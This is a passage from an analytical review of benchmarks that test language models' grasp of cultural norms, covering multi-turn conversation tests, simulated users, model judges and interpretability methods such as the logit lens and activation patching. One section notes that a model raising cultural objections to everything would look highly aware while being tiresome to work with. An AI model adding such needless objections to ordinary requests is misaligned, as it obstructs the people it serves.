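GPT-6 Astra scored 24 points higher overall than GPT-4o, which the taarof study also tested. This is another reason not to assume that the old taarof scores still hold. Even the best models were much better at recognizing mock politeness than at describing who would notice it. The leaderboard has no human scores, so it is hard to tell how far 58% is from what an attentive Chinese viewer would score. Viewers might also disagree with the commentator.

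Part of a model's score may come from exposure to the drama in training. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names in 508 items but kept the dialogue and relationships, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell from 68% to 58%. Adding a definition of mock politeness to the prompt also lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for all three models tested this way, although definitions had helped slightly in the earlier study. A definition is useful for sorting remarks into categories, but most of the questions here are about what people mean or think. Describing veiled attacks in the prompt may also lead a model to misread sincere compliments as attacks.

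Both Chinese tests measure how models interpret remarks, while the taarof test measures how they respond. The Chinese tests also reveal less about cultural differences, because English speakers insult each other politely too. When Kang and colleagues trained a small model on the Chinese drama, it became slightly better at detecting sarcasm in English. A model can therefore do well on the Chinese tests by understanding irony in general. The taarof test depends more on knowing a local custom, because accepting a colleague's lunch too quickly is a mistake only where people are expected to refuse first.

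## Whether models follow cultural norms over a whole conversation

The taarof test ends after a single reply, so it cannot show whether a model keeps following a norm as a conversation goes on or corrects an earlier mistake. Several recent studies therefore test models over several turns. The researchers suspected that a model can answer a question about a norm correctly and still break the norm in conversation. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B recognised a taboo but violated it when an English question touched on it only indirectly. According to *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), models reliably work out a user's background but don't adapt their answers to it unless guided to reason about it. The size of this gap matters in practice because developers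 could rely on knowledge tests, which are easier to run, if they ranked models in the same order as conversations do.

Tests of conversation often mix three abilities. The first is recognizing when someone in a dialogue breaks a norm. The second is choosing a fitting style, such as reporting a success modestly or proudly. The third, and hardest, is behaving appropriately over several turns while pursuing a goal, when nobody mentions the norm. People can also have one of these abilities without another. For example, many people notice tactless remarks in a film but make similar ones themselves.

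### Spotting a broken norm and repairing it

*NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) is an early dataset for the first ability. ChatGPT wrote its 4,231 two-person dialogues in Chinese and English, based on about 130 norms for each culture that native speakers had checked. The norms cover things people do in conversation, such as apologizing, making requests and replying to compliments. For example, when a senior colleague praises a junior one, the Chinese norm is for the junior colleague to mention their shortcomings and promise to learn from their seniors, while the American norm is to say thank you.

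ChatGPT then labelled every turn as keeping the norm, breaking it or having nothing to do with it, and two annotators corrected its labels in 200 dialogues per language. It had caught 86% of the violations in Chinese and 99% in English, but only 54% of the turns it flagged in Chinese and 51% in English were violations. Many of the false alarms were turns that led up to a violation. The prompt had stated the norm, so a lack of information about it doesn't explain the errors. That version of ChatGPT is long obsolete, but a model that judges conversations still has to do the same task.

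People from different cultures also act differently after someone breaks a norm. In *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 10,800 dialogues in American English, Chinese and Korean. In a third of them, a speaker breaks a norm and then repairs the damage. The table shows how often each kind of repair appears in these dialogues and the most common order of repairs.

| | English | Chinese | Korean |
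|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 98.7% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
| Explanation | 91.1% | 88.1% | 86.3% |
| Empathy | 90.6% | 62.0% | 89.2% |
| Compensation | 82.8% | 79.3% | 72.4% |
| Humour | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| Most common order | explanation, apology, compensation | apology, explanation, compensation | empathy, apology, explanation |

The different orders may reflect cultural variation, as Hong and colleagues interpret them, but the table describes what GPT-4.1 writes when asked for an American, Chinese or Korean dialogue. Recordings of real apologies would be needed to show that people follow the same orders. The Korean norms also have an odd origin, because a language model derived these rules for conversation from South Koreans' answers about their values in the World Values Survey. Native speakers or cultural experts then validated the rules.

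The researchers also trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini on a sample of these dialogues and another on NormDial. Both copies continued 100 conversations in which someone had just broken a norm, and human raters preferred the first copy's continuation in 82% of cases. The two training sets differ in many ways besides repair, including which model wrote them, so the repairs may explain only part of this preference.

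### Choosing a style for the person and the occasion

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) combines six situations, such as accepting food or giving critical feedback, with eight relationships, such as husband and wife, boss and employee, or neighbours. For each of the 48 combinations, OpenAI's o3 wrote an opening line and five possible replies. In one conversation, a friend asks what changed after a failed exam. All five replies report a better study routine, but the proud one predicts success in every future exam, while the humble one says the failure was a reminder to work harder.

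Three people from each of eight countries picked the reply that suited their own norms. The Nigerians chose insistent replies about food and gifts in every kind of relationship. The Indians chose replies that showed more gratitude at work than in the family, where people expect help as a duty. With three raters per country, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a single politeness setting for each country would often be wrong.

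Five models then received the situation, the relationship and the country, and chose a reply. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among them.

| Country | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 56% | 73% |
| United States | 56% | 71% |
| Mexico | 46% | 67% |
| China | 48% | 65% |
| Japan | 46% | 60% |
| Nigeria | 54% | 60% |
| South Korea | 48% | 56% |
| India | 44% | 54% |

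Havaldar and colleagues conclude that models adapt best to Western norms. On average, the five models scored 64% for the United States and 49% for India. But each score is based on 48 questions, so its margin of error is about 14 points.

The scoring is also generous, but unevenly so. The researchers accepted any reply within 0.674 standard deviations of the raters' mean, after rounding the ends of that range to whole numbers. Suppose the replies run from 1 (proudest) to 5 (humblest), and the raters choose 2, 2 and 4. The mean is 2.67 and the standard deviation 0.94, so the accepted range runs from 2.03 to 3.30, which rounds to replies 2 and 3. Reply 3 counts as correct although no rater chose it, while reply 4, which one rater did choose, counts as wrong. If the raters choose 1, 2 and 3, three of the five replies count as correct, and random guessing would be right 60% of the time. Accuracies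 around 55% may therefore reflect little knowledge of style.

The study did not separately test whether the models knew a country's customs, so it cannot show whether that knowledge helps a model choose the right tone. The models also chose from a list and never had to continue the conversation. The raters said what a person should reply, which leaves open whether a chatbot should talk the same way.

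### Agreeing to the pork buffet

*SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge and behaviour in the same conversation. Its 3,060 scenarios cover 60 countries and are based on etiquette and holidays from the Cultural Atlas and on answers to the World Values Survey. Two models play the characters. One is instructed to propose something that would offend, and the other, the model under test, is given only its own goal and the characters' identities.

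In one scenario, three university students want to celebrate an investment in their company. Mike suggests a pork barbecue buffet. GPT-4o, playing Kim, says that sounds delicious, although their partner Emily is from Saudi Arabia. Mike then asks whether the buffet might be inappropriate because Emily is coming. GPT-4o replies that people in Saudi Arabia generally avoid pork and suggests a buffet with other dishes. It gets credit for knowledge but not for awareness, which requires raising the problem unprompted. The conversation then turns to a value from the survey, and the judge scores the model's behaviour from 0 to 3.

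| Model | Awareness | Knowledge of customs | Knowledge of values | Behaviour (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 58% | 45% | 2.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 53% | 41% | 2.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 45% | 41% | 2.02 |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 61% | 31% | 1.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 50% | 37% | 1.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 20% | 24% | 1.87 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise the gap between knowing customs and using them. Their best example is GPT-4o, which knew the most customs of all 14 models but often failed to mention them in time. Still, models with more knowledge tended to behave better. Across the 14 models, the behaviour score correlates at 0.84 with knowledge of customs and at 0.90 with knowledge of values. Part of this reflects the difference between strong and weak models, but the correlation with knowledge of customs is still 0.69 without Mistral-7B and the three Llama 2 models, which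 know the fewest customs. A knowledge test would have given a developer a fair idea of which models behave better, but not of whether a given model would mention a relevant custom in time.

The Llama 3.1 models did the opposite of GPT-4o and raised problems more often than they could name the custom involved. In one case, Llama avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch person because of their association with death in China, but it could not identify them as mourning flowers in the Netherlands too. This may be sensible caution. But because the scenarios are built around a conflict, a model that raised cultural objections to everything would appear highly aware, even though it would be tiresome to work with.

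The behaviour score also has problems. The judge's instructions tie it to the second half of the conversation, about the value, while most of the knowledge in the examples concerns the custom in the first half. A gap between what GPT-4o knows about pork and how it behaves on a question about trust in the press therefore isn't evidence of unused knowledge. The paper also defines the middle scores in two opposite ways. In the main text, a model gets 1 if it reaches its goal but ignores other people's expectations, and 2 if it respects them but gives up the goal. The instructions to the judge reverse these definitions. GPT-4o scored 1 in half of its conversations and 2 in almost none, so in half of them it either ignored people's expectations or gave up its goal, depending on which definition the judge followed.

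### Giving advice without knowing the taboos

Most people use a chatbot for help rather than asking it to play a colleague. In *CultureConverse*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulated users from 58 groups in ten East and Southeast Asian regions, including Tamil Hindus in Malaysia and Catholics in Vietnam. Each simulated user reveals its circumstances over three to five stages. The assistant sees only the chat, while the judge also sees a list of taboos, dangerous suggestions and criteria for success. Each of the 18 models tested had 14,610 conversations, half in English and half in the local language.

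In one conversation, a Malaysian Chinese father meets a hotel manager about a tea ceremony for his child's wedding. The hidden list includes not burning incense indoors at a hotel banquet and not holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month. GPT-5 mini is one of the models tested, and it also plays all the users and judges all the conversations.

| Model | Average for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (1–5) | Conversations without a violation |
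|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.28 | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.11 | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.66 | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.56 | 75.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.51 | 77.9% |
| Mistral Small | 3.25 | 68.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on both measures. It is hard to tell how much of any score is about culture. The list for the wedding also covers bribery, fire regulations and a written contract, which matter to anyone who hires a banquet hall. Half of the scenarios contain an added trap, either a clash between cultures or a taboo. These traps lowered the models' average scores by only 0.04 to 0.08 points on the five-point scale, so the models probably differ mostly in how well they give advice in general.

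Tan and colleagues did not test the 18 models' cultural knowledge, but they did give a multiple-choice test on culture to two small models that they later trained. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56% of the questions correctly, and SEA-LION, a model made for Southeast Asia, answered 49%. Llama also scored higher in English conversations, 3.03 against 2.83, but SEA-LION scored higher in the local languages, 2.76 against 2.46. The model with the higher knowledge score was therefore the better adviser in English and the worse one in the local languages, though two models are far too few to establish a pattern. Training on 27,860 of the best simulated dialogues raised the two models' multiple-choice scores by 0.9 and 0.5 points, and their conversation scores by 0.03 to 0.09 points. Training on dialogues thus seems to add a little cultural knowledge, or at least a little skill at answering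 such questions.

### Learning a norm by breaking it

*Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (Liu, Reichart and Korhonen, 2026) tests whether models can learn from others' reactions to their cultural mistakes, as people who move abroad do. In its 1,264 scenarios, set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, a model tries to get something from a character who agrees only if the model follows certain norms. The character may turn cold or refuse but never explains why.

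One character is Stacey Wilson, who manages freight in a fruit-growing region of New Zealand. The model's goal is to secure a long-term contract for transport and cold storage. Stacey jokes and chats, but she expects the model to speak directly, give practical figures and not reopen points they have agreed on. After the conversation, a judge gives the model 1 if it followed all the norms, 0 if it followed only some and −1 if it committed any offence.

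Six small models (roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters) went through the same scenarios three times. In the most successful version, the model reviewed each conversation and the change in its score, then wrote notes on the norms it inferred. It received these notes on the next attempt.

| Model | Without memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.06 | 0.16 |
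| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.13 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.18 | −0.06 |

All six gains are statistically significant. Asking the models to think about the applicable norms before each reply helped much less consistently. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of the notes, because the model was repeating a scenario it had already played and knew how its score had changed. On new scenarios from the same cultures, the notes still raised Gemma 4 E4B's score by 0.12 and Qwen3-8B's by 0.06. Gemma also improved from −0.42 to −0.03 on 15 scenarios with invented norms, such as showing special respect to children. Because that norm was invented, the model must have learned it from the conversations or the scores.

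Liu and colleagues also compared the models' notes with the real norms by sentence-embedding similarity. Inferring the norms well did not lead to better behaviour. Most models' notes were closest to the real norms for China and France and furthest from them for Japan and New Zealand, but behaviour was best for New Zealand and worst for China and Japan. The researchers call this a gap between inference and execution. Another explanation is that some norms require no learning. Chatbots are friendly, clear and practical anyway, so a model could satisfy Stacey Wilson without inferring anything about New Zealand's norms. The similarity measure is also crude. It matched a note about deferring to a Japanese host's pace with a norm about the host opening the meeting with a short speech, a different rule on the same topic.

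### Simulated users and real ones

In three of these studies, a model plays the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) checked how well simulated users represent real ones. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a GPT-4o shopping assistant to change orders or return goods, and the study compared their results with those for simulated users. The tasks did not involve cultural customs.

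The simulated customers were more polite than the real ones and asked more questions. The same assistant completed 67% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the assistant had never completed for a simulated customer in five attempts to those it had always completed. This selection made its average success rate with simulated customers 50%. Its average with Americans was 45%, but the gap at each level averaged 15 points. On the hardest tasks, it succeeded with 31% of Americans instead of 0%, and on tasks it had completed for simulated customers 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39%. Some gap would appear even if the researchers repeated the test with the same simulator, since the assistant may fail a task five times in a row by chance.

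The gap was smaller for speakers of Standard American English (12 points) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20). Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 13 points for Standard American English speakers, 16 for Kenyans, 18 for Nigerians and 19 for Indians. Simulated users therefore seem least realistic for some of the people cultural tests are meant to include. The simulated users' politeness would be a bigger problem in a test of manners than in a test set in a shop, because a user who stays gracious after an insult gives the model no reason to apologise.

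Simulated people can also be too strict. The instructions for characters like Stacey Wilson forbid them to agree to even a good offer if the model has missed a single norm on the list. Real managers overlook small lapses, especially by foreigners. The characters behave as people from their culture do in an etiquette guide, which is close to a stereotype. Liu and colleagues asked people from the five cultures to review 100 of the scenarios, but not the resulting conversations. The reviewers found 96% plausible and 90% free of stereotypes, and most of the cases they objected to involved Japanese women.

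### Scripts that give the answer away

A conversation can't test whether a model knows an unspoken norm if the other speaker states it first. In the celebration scenario, after the issue of the pork, Mike asks Kim, who is Vietnamese, whether he has confidence in the press, and adds that people in Vietnam tend to trust the media. GPT-4o agrees, but this was the value it was supposed to know without being told. Mike's model is also instructed to state the custom openly if the other character still hasn't recognised it.

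The wedding conversation has a similar flaw. The assistant is supposed to work out the hidden constraints from what the father says, but the father points out that it forgot about fire safety and incense. The judge still gave the assistant 5 out of 5 for helpfulness.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna to check 60 successful conversations for such leaks. It found five (8.3%) in which the character had given the norm away. That rate is low, but it depends on another model's judgment and leaves out subtler hints. If the context shows that the partner is Japanese and the setting is a formal business dinner, a model may infer that etiquette is being tested and be more careful than it would be in an ordinary chat.

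### Checking the judges against people

These studies give the model judge the norm in writing, as the taarof study did with GPT-4, so the judge doesn't need prior knowledge of the culture. This reduces the risk that it will make the same mistakes as the models it scores. It can still misinterpret a conversation, as ChatGPT did when it flagged harmless turns, or give higher scores to a familiar style.

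Wu and colleagues had two graduate students score 450 conversations. GPT-4o, the model used as the judge, agreed with them in 88% of cases on awareness and customs, 92% on values and 84% on behaviour. This agreement is high enough to distinguish GPT-4.1 from Llama 2, but hardly high enough to distinguish GPT-4o from Qwen3-32B, whose behaviour scores differ by 0.03. The 450 conversations included none by GPT-4.1, the highest-scoring model.

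For the advice conversations, 42 people from the relevant regions rated 1,250 dialogues, with three people rating each. GPT-5 mini's ratings were within one point of the human consensus in 90% of cases, while two people were within one point of each other in 87.5%. One point is a wide margin when the averages of all 18 models lie between 3.25 and 4.28, so the average differences are more informative. On average, GPT-5 mini was 0.58 points from the consensus, and two people were 0.73 points apart. The consensus averages three ratings, which removes some of their noise, so the smaller difference doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is a better judge than a person. If people's errors are independent and roughly normal, a fourth person would be about 0.59 points from the average of the other three, so GPT-5 mini did about as well as one more human rater.

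That is a respectable result, but the people rated dialogues in which the assistant had seen the hidden criteria. The assistants in the actual test had not seen them, and their mistakes may be harder to judge. Tan and colleagues also tried 11 models as judges, alone and in groups of three. Among the single models, GPT-5 mini agreed most closely with people, and it was competitive with the best groups.

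Gemma 4 31B judged the repeated conversations and also played the characters in them. Two people checked 60 of its verdicts, and both accepted 92% of them. When Qwen3-32B was used for both roles, the figure was only 73%, so the choice of judge can matter a great deal.

GPT-4o's scores for the dialogues about repairing a violation also correlated highly with those of Korean and Chinese graduate students, at 0.93 and 0.95. Much of this agreement comes from dialogues written to be offensive, which both GPT-4o and the students rated low. GPT-4o gave the Chinese repair dialogues an average of 3.5 out of 5 for respecting social norms, while the students gave them 4.5. GPT-4o apparently marked the dialogues down for the original offence even though the speakers had made up for it.

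In all three studies with simulated conversations, the top-ranked model came from the same developer as the judge. GPT-4o ranked GPT-4.1 first, GPT-5 mini ranked itself first, and Gemma 4 31B ranked a smaller Gemma first. This could be a coincidence, since the winners were also among the stronger or newer models in each comparison. Scoring the same conversations with a judge from another developer would show whether the ranking changes. Havaldar and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the correct answers from people, which was possible only because their models chose from a fixed list of replies.

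## Whether cultural knowledge is missing or present but unused

A chatbot that immediately accepts a lunch offer in Tehran may never have learned that people there refuse at first, or it may have learned the custom and failed to apply it. Both failures produce the same reply, but they need different remedies. A model that lacks the norm needs new information, from more training text or from a description of the norm in the prompt. A model that has already learned the norm would gain little from more text about Iran, and may only need a better prompt, a chance to reason before it answers, or training in when to apply the norm.

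Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how often models lack a fact and how often they store it but fail to recall it. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the part of the article that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it without that text. Two of the four questions reverse the fact. Instead of asking where Oasis played their first gig, for example, they ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not recall 25% to 33%. The definitions widen this gap, since a stored fact needs one success in two attempts and a known fact needs four out of four. Even so, missing facts seem to have become a smaller part of the problem. *Why Does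 ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (2023) traced only 6 of 46 factual errors to failed recall and the rest to missing knowledge, although by a different test.

Norms are harder to test this way because a model would seldom have learned a rule like the one about refusing lunch from a single article. Researchers have therefore looked for cultural knowledge in models' activations.

### Three tools for looking inside a model

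A language model keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each word of the prompt, and each of its layers adds an update to those numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final word's hidden state into a score for every word in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next word.

The logit lens applies this conversion to an earlier state, such as the one after layer 10, as if that were the last layer. As a toy example, suppose a prompt asks for the Finnish sky god, the vocabulary contains only Zeus and Ukko (the right answer), and a hidden state has two numbers. The score for Zeus is twice the first number, and Ukko's score is the second number. If the state after layer 10 is (1, 0), the scores are 2 and 0, which gives Zeus a probability of 88%. If the state after layer 20 is (1, 3), the scores are 2 and 3, which gives Ukko a probability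 of 73%. The lens shows that Ukko overtakes Zeus somewhere between the two layers.

The logit lens does not show that layer 10 lacked the information, which may have been there in a form that only later layers turn into a word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to produce plausible words for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and proposes a version with a separately trained converter for each layer. The lens also shows only the next word, so it can't show a whole norm such as "refuse twice, then accept". *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* reports that the lens returned "Here" at every layer of Qwen3.6-27B, because the chat format made the model start its replies with that word.

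In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer, and substitutes it for the corresponding state while the model processes a second prompt. If the answer changes, the saved state carried something that distinguishes the prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from a prompt the model answers correctly into one it answers incorrectly tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the right answer, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether the state is necessary.

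In late layers, the state already contains the finished answer, so patching merely copies it. To distinguish copied answers from ones the model worked out itself, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, patched from a prompt that stated the user's country into one that did not, and labelled the options A and B in the first but 1 and 2 in the second. If the patched model replies "B", it has copied the answer, but if it replies "2", the second prompt's label for the local name, it has received the cultural information and worked out the answer itself. In Gemma 2 9B, replies of the second kind appeared mainly when the patch was applied between layers 23 and 30 of 42. This shows what a state can do when a researcher inserts it, but not that the model would use the same information in an ordinary conversation.

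Attention knockout disables links between words. A model uses earlier words through components called attention heads, each of which gives those words weights that add up to 1. Setting a link's raw score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0, 0.6 and 0.4. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that link. If it doesn't, the information may have taken another route, or later layers may have compensated.

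Arif and colleagues used knockout to study how models respond to false statements about customs, such as the claim that Indonesians open presents immediately, when the custom is to wait. With such claims in the prompt, only 18% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 14% of Gemma 3 12B's followed the real custom. Blocking all attention to the claim raised these figures to 58% and 67%, about the same as when the prompt never contained it. This is expected, since the models could no longer read the claim. A more informative result is that blocking it in just four of Llama's 32 layers or six of Gemma's 48 achieved most of the effect. But knockout cannot supply knowledge a model lacks. Where a model had given the right advice when told only the country, complete knockout brought 89% of Llama's answers and 86% of Gemma's into line with the custom, compared with just 14% and 26% where the original advice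 was wrong.

### From topic to culture to answer

In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder for each layer so that they could get more than one word out of it. A decoder is a second language model that receives the first model's activations and answers a question about them, such as "What is the assistant thinking about?" They applied the decoders to three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters as the models answered questions in English about everyday life in ten countries.

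One example question was about popular snacks in South Korean shopping malls. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoded text mentioned snacks at layer 8, Japanese snacks from layer 10 to layer 14, and Korean snacks at layer 18. At layer 22 it mentioned hotteok, the filled pancake that Llama gave as its answer. On average, the topic, culture and answer appeared in that order in all three models. For Llama, which has 32 layers, the table shows how early the decoded text named the right country and how often it did so across all layers.

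| Country | Average first layer | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 12.8 | 51% |
| United States | 13.2 | 38% |
| Spain | 13.9 | 53% |
| South Korea | 15.5 | 50% |
| Indonesia | 15.6 | 48% |
| Greece | 15.8 | 53% |
| Iran | 16.5 | 40% |
| Ethiopia | 17.9 | 44% |
| Azerbaijan | 18.4 | 22% |
| Algeria | 21.9 | 7% |

Countries that are less prominent in English text tend to appear later. Before Algeria appeared, the decoded text often mentioned North Africa, France or Morocco. The most common wrong country was Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma 3 4B.

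A late layer might explain why a model fails to name an Algerian dish it has stored, because few layers remain for finding the answer. But the questions about Algeria named the country, so the delay doesn't mean that Llama was slow to identify it. The decoder is also a language model, and it may supply "Japan" itself when the activations are unclear. The decoders named the United States less often than Ethiopia, which Yu and colleagues connect with the models' tendency to assume America by default. If the score can be low even for the country a model has the most knowledge of, a low score is poor evidence that it has little knowledge of Algeria.

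### Recognising a god without naming it

Researchers can use myths to ask the same question about many cultures, with one right answer for each. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* covers 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in each of ten traditions, including Greek and Mesopotamian, for a total of 270 figures. It tests 18 open models with 1 billion to 34 billion parameters.

The study compares three tasks. In the linear probe, the model read a sentence that gave a figure's name and role but not its culture, and a classifier had to identify the culture from the model's activations. In the open question, the model was given the culture and the role and had to produce the name. The multiple-choice version of this question listed the ten figures who fill the same role in the ten traditions. This version controls for question format because guessing is right about 10% of the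 time, as it is with the probe.

| Model | Probe | Multiple choice | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79% | 20% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

The study concludes that the models represent the cultures well but lose the information when they write the answer. The control supports part of this, because a model that picks Ukko from ten sky gods has evidently learned something about Ukko, and most models could pick far more names than they could produce. Format therefore can't be ruled out as a factor, but the 41-point gap between choosing and writing is a real difference in what the models can do.

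It is less certain whether the models knew the missing answers but did not use them. The probe had to identify the culture from a name, while the open question required the model to produce a name from the culture. A model could link Ukko strongly to Finland but "Finnish sky god" only weakly to Ukko. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues found that models recognise answers to reversed questions even when they cannot produce them. Spelling also explains much of the probe's score, since a classifier given only the letters of the names was right 60% of the time. And when a model failed all five wordings of a question, its five wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. This looks more like guessing than like the model repeatedly answering Zeus in place of a name it knew.

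Activation patching had its greatest effect in the last quarter of the layers, which the researchers interpret as the place where culture determines the answer. But late patches tend to copy finished answers, and this experiment lacked the different option labels that Veselovsky and colleagues used to detect copying. Under the logit lens, the right names emerged only in the last 12% of layers, but the lens would miss a name that earlier layers held in another form. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, so the models might have recovered some of the lost names with more computation. They call any extension of their findings beyond folklore a conjecture.

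### Knowing that Holi is Indian

In the myth study, the right answer is always a name. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) instead examines whether models use an association when they make a decision. One question is which of two equally experienced presenters a festival should choose for a talk on feng shui. The options are a Chinese person, a white American and "either could be chosen". The benchmark's correct answer is the Chinese person. The researchers do not defend this judgement, since they only want to know how a model arrives at it.

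They wrote 847 pairs of such questions about 66 cultural items. For the Indian festival Holi, one version offers an Indian and someone from an unrelated group, and the other replaces the Indian with, say, a Cambodian. For each version they computed

S = log [P(either) / (P(first person) + P(second person))]

and took the difference between the versions. Suppose the model gives "either" a probability of 60% when the Indian is among the options and 90% when not. Then S is 0.41 in one case and 2.20 in the other, so the presence of the Indian shifts the decision by 1.79. To measure knowledge, the researchers kept the people and the items but asked only which identity is most associated with Holi, with "neither" as the third option, and computed the same difference.

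They then looked for attention heads whose links from a person to the item distinguished the two versions, and found two or three per model. The last two columns of the table show how much each effect changed after they cut the link between the related identity and the item in those heads.

| Model | Effect on decision | Effect on association | Decision after knockout | Association after knockout |
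|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.45 | 12.31 | −23.5% | −26.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.95 | 8.69 | −13.2% | −4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 4.90 | −16.4% | −31.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.91 | 4.57 | −12.3% | −12.3% |

Cutting the same links in randomly chosen heads typically changed the decision effect by at most about 1%, and none of the 400 random trials changed it as much as cutting the links in the selected heads did. The selected heads therefore contribute to the decision, but at least three-quarters of the effect remained after their links were cut, either because other parts of the model carry it or because later layers compensated.

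Floro and Benedetto conclude that models have three to six times more cultural knowledge than they use in decisions. The ratio compares shifts on a logarithmic scale, so it does not mean that models have three to six times as many associations as they use. Gemma's choices are easier to interpret. It picked the related identity in 89% of the association questions and 26% of the decisions, so it usually had the knowledge but seldom used it to decide. This need not be a failure, since an organiser who knows where feng shui comes from may still refuse to choose between equally experienced speakers by ethnicity.

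The knockout also shows that cultural knowledge and its use are hard to separate inside the model. Except in Gemma, cutting the links weakened the association at least as much as the decision, so the same heads contribute to both. When Floro and Benedetto instead doubled or tripled the strength of the links, the share of cultural questions on which the models chose the related identity rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points, a small effect for a supposed bottleneck.

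### From gods and festivals to refusing an invitation

Sky gods, snacks and festivals have short names that appear in text next to the name of a country. A conversational norm usually has no name, and it depends on who is speaking to whom. A model also has to apply the norm at the right moment, often in place of a more common reply such as "Thanks, I'd love to", which is how most English texts continue after an invitation. A model is therefore more likely to leave a norm unused than a fact, even when it has learned both. But people also write much less about how to decline lunch than about Holi, so a model is also more likely not to have learned the norm at all.

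The closest evidence on norms comes from Arif and colleagues, whose situations include criticising a colleague in Thailand. Given only the country, Llama, Gemma and Qwen chose the customary behaviour from two options in 76%, 84% and 87% of cases, but followed it in only 58%, 63% and 75% of cases when they wrote their own advice. Lucky guesses could explain most or all of this gap. A model that knew half of the customs and guessed the rest would choose correctly 75% of the time. Correcting for such guesses gives estimates of 51%, 67% and 75% for the share of customs each model knew. These are 7 percentage points below the share Llama followed in its own advice, 4 points above Gemma's and about equal to Qwen's. The correction is crude, because a model can often guess the polite option without knowing the country. Still, the gap between choosing and writing gives little reason to believe that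 these models know many norms they don't use.

The gap is larger for taboos. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* covers 2,021 taboos in 77 countries and territories. One is giving a green hat to a Chinese man, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised a taboo but broke it in response to a less direct question in 68% of cases, and Qwen3-8B did so in 63%. The standard for recognition must have been lenient, because GPT-4o-mini was counted as recognising 95% of the taboos but answered only 76% of the yes-or-no questions about them correctly. Even under a much stricter standard, though, the models would probably still have broken many taboos they knew.

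For subtler differences, missing knowledge is the more likely explanation. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked chatbots about everyday norms in 90 societies, a task that did not require applying cultural knowledge in a conversation. The chatbots still identified the stricter societies poorly with every wording of the question. A model may thus have learned about the green hat but almost nothing about how Algerians and Saudis differ in everyday manners.

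### What local-language prompts reveal

The large gains from Persian prompts in the taarof test look like evidence of unused knowledge. A prompt does not change a model's weights, so a model that behaves better when a user writes in Persian must already have contained whatever produced the improvement.

But the prompt may have changed only the style of the reply. A model can repeat the set phrases of refusal in Persian text without connecting them to Iran or to the other speaker's intentions. A researcher could test for this by writing an offer of lunch in Persian but setting it in a Toronto office between two Canadians. A model that uses knowledge of Iranian manners should accept more readily in that setting, while one that has only switched to the habits of Persian text should keep refusing.

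Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate access to knowledge from skill in a language. They put multiple-choice questions to about 80 models in English and in 13 other languages. Some questions were about the local culture, and others had nothing to do with any culture. The difference between languages on the neutral questions measures how much better a model handles English, and subtracting it from the difference on cultural questions should leave the effect on access to cultural knowledge:

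corrected advantage = (local − English, cultural questions) − (local − English, neutral questions)

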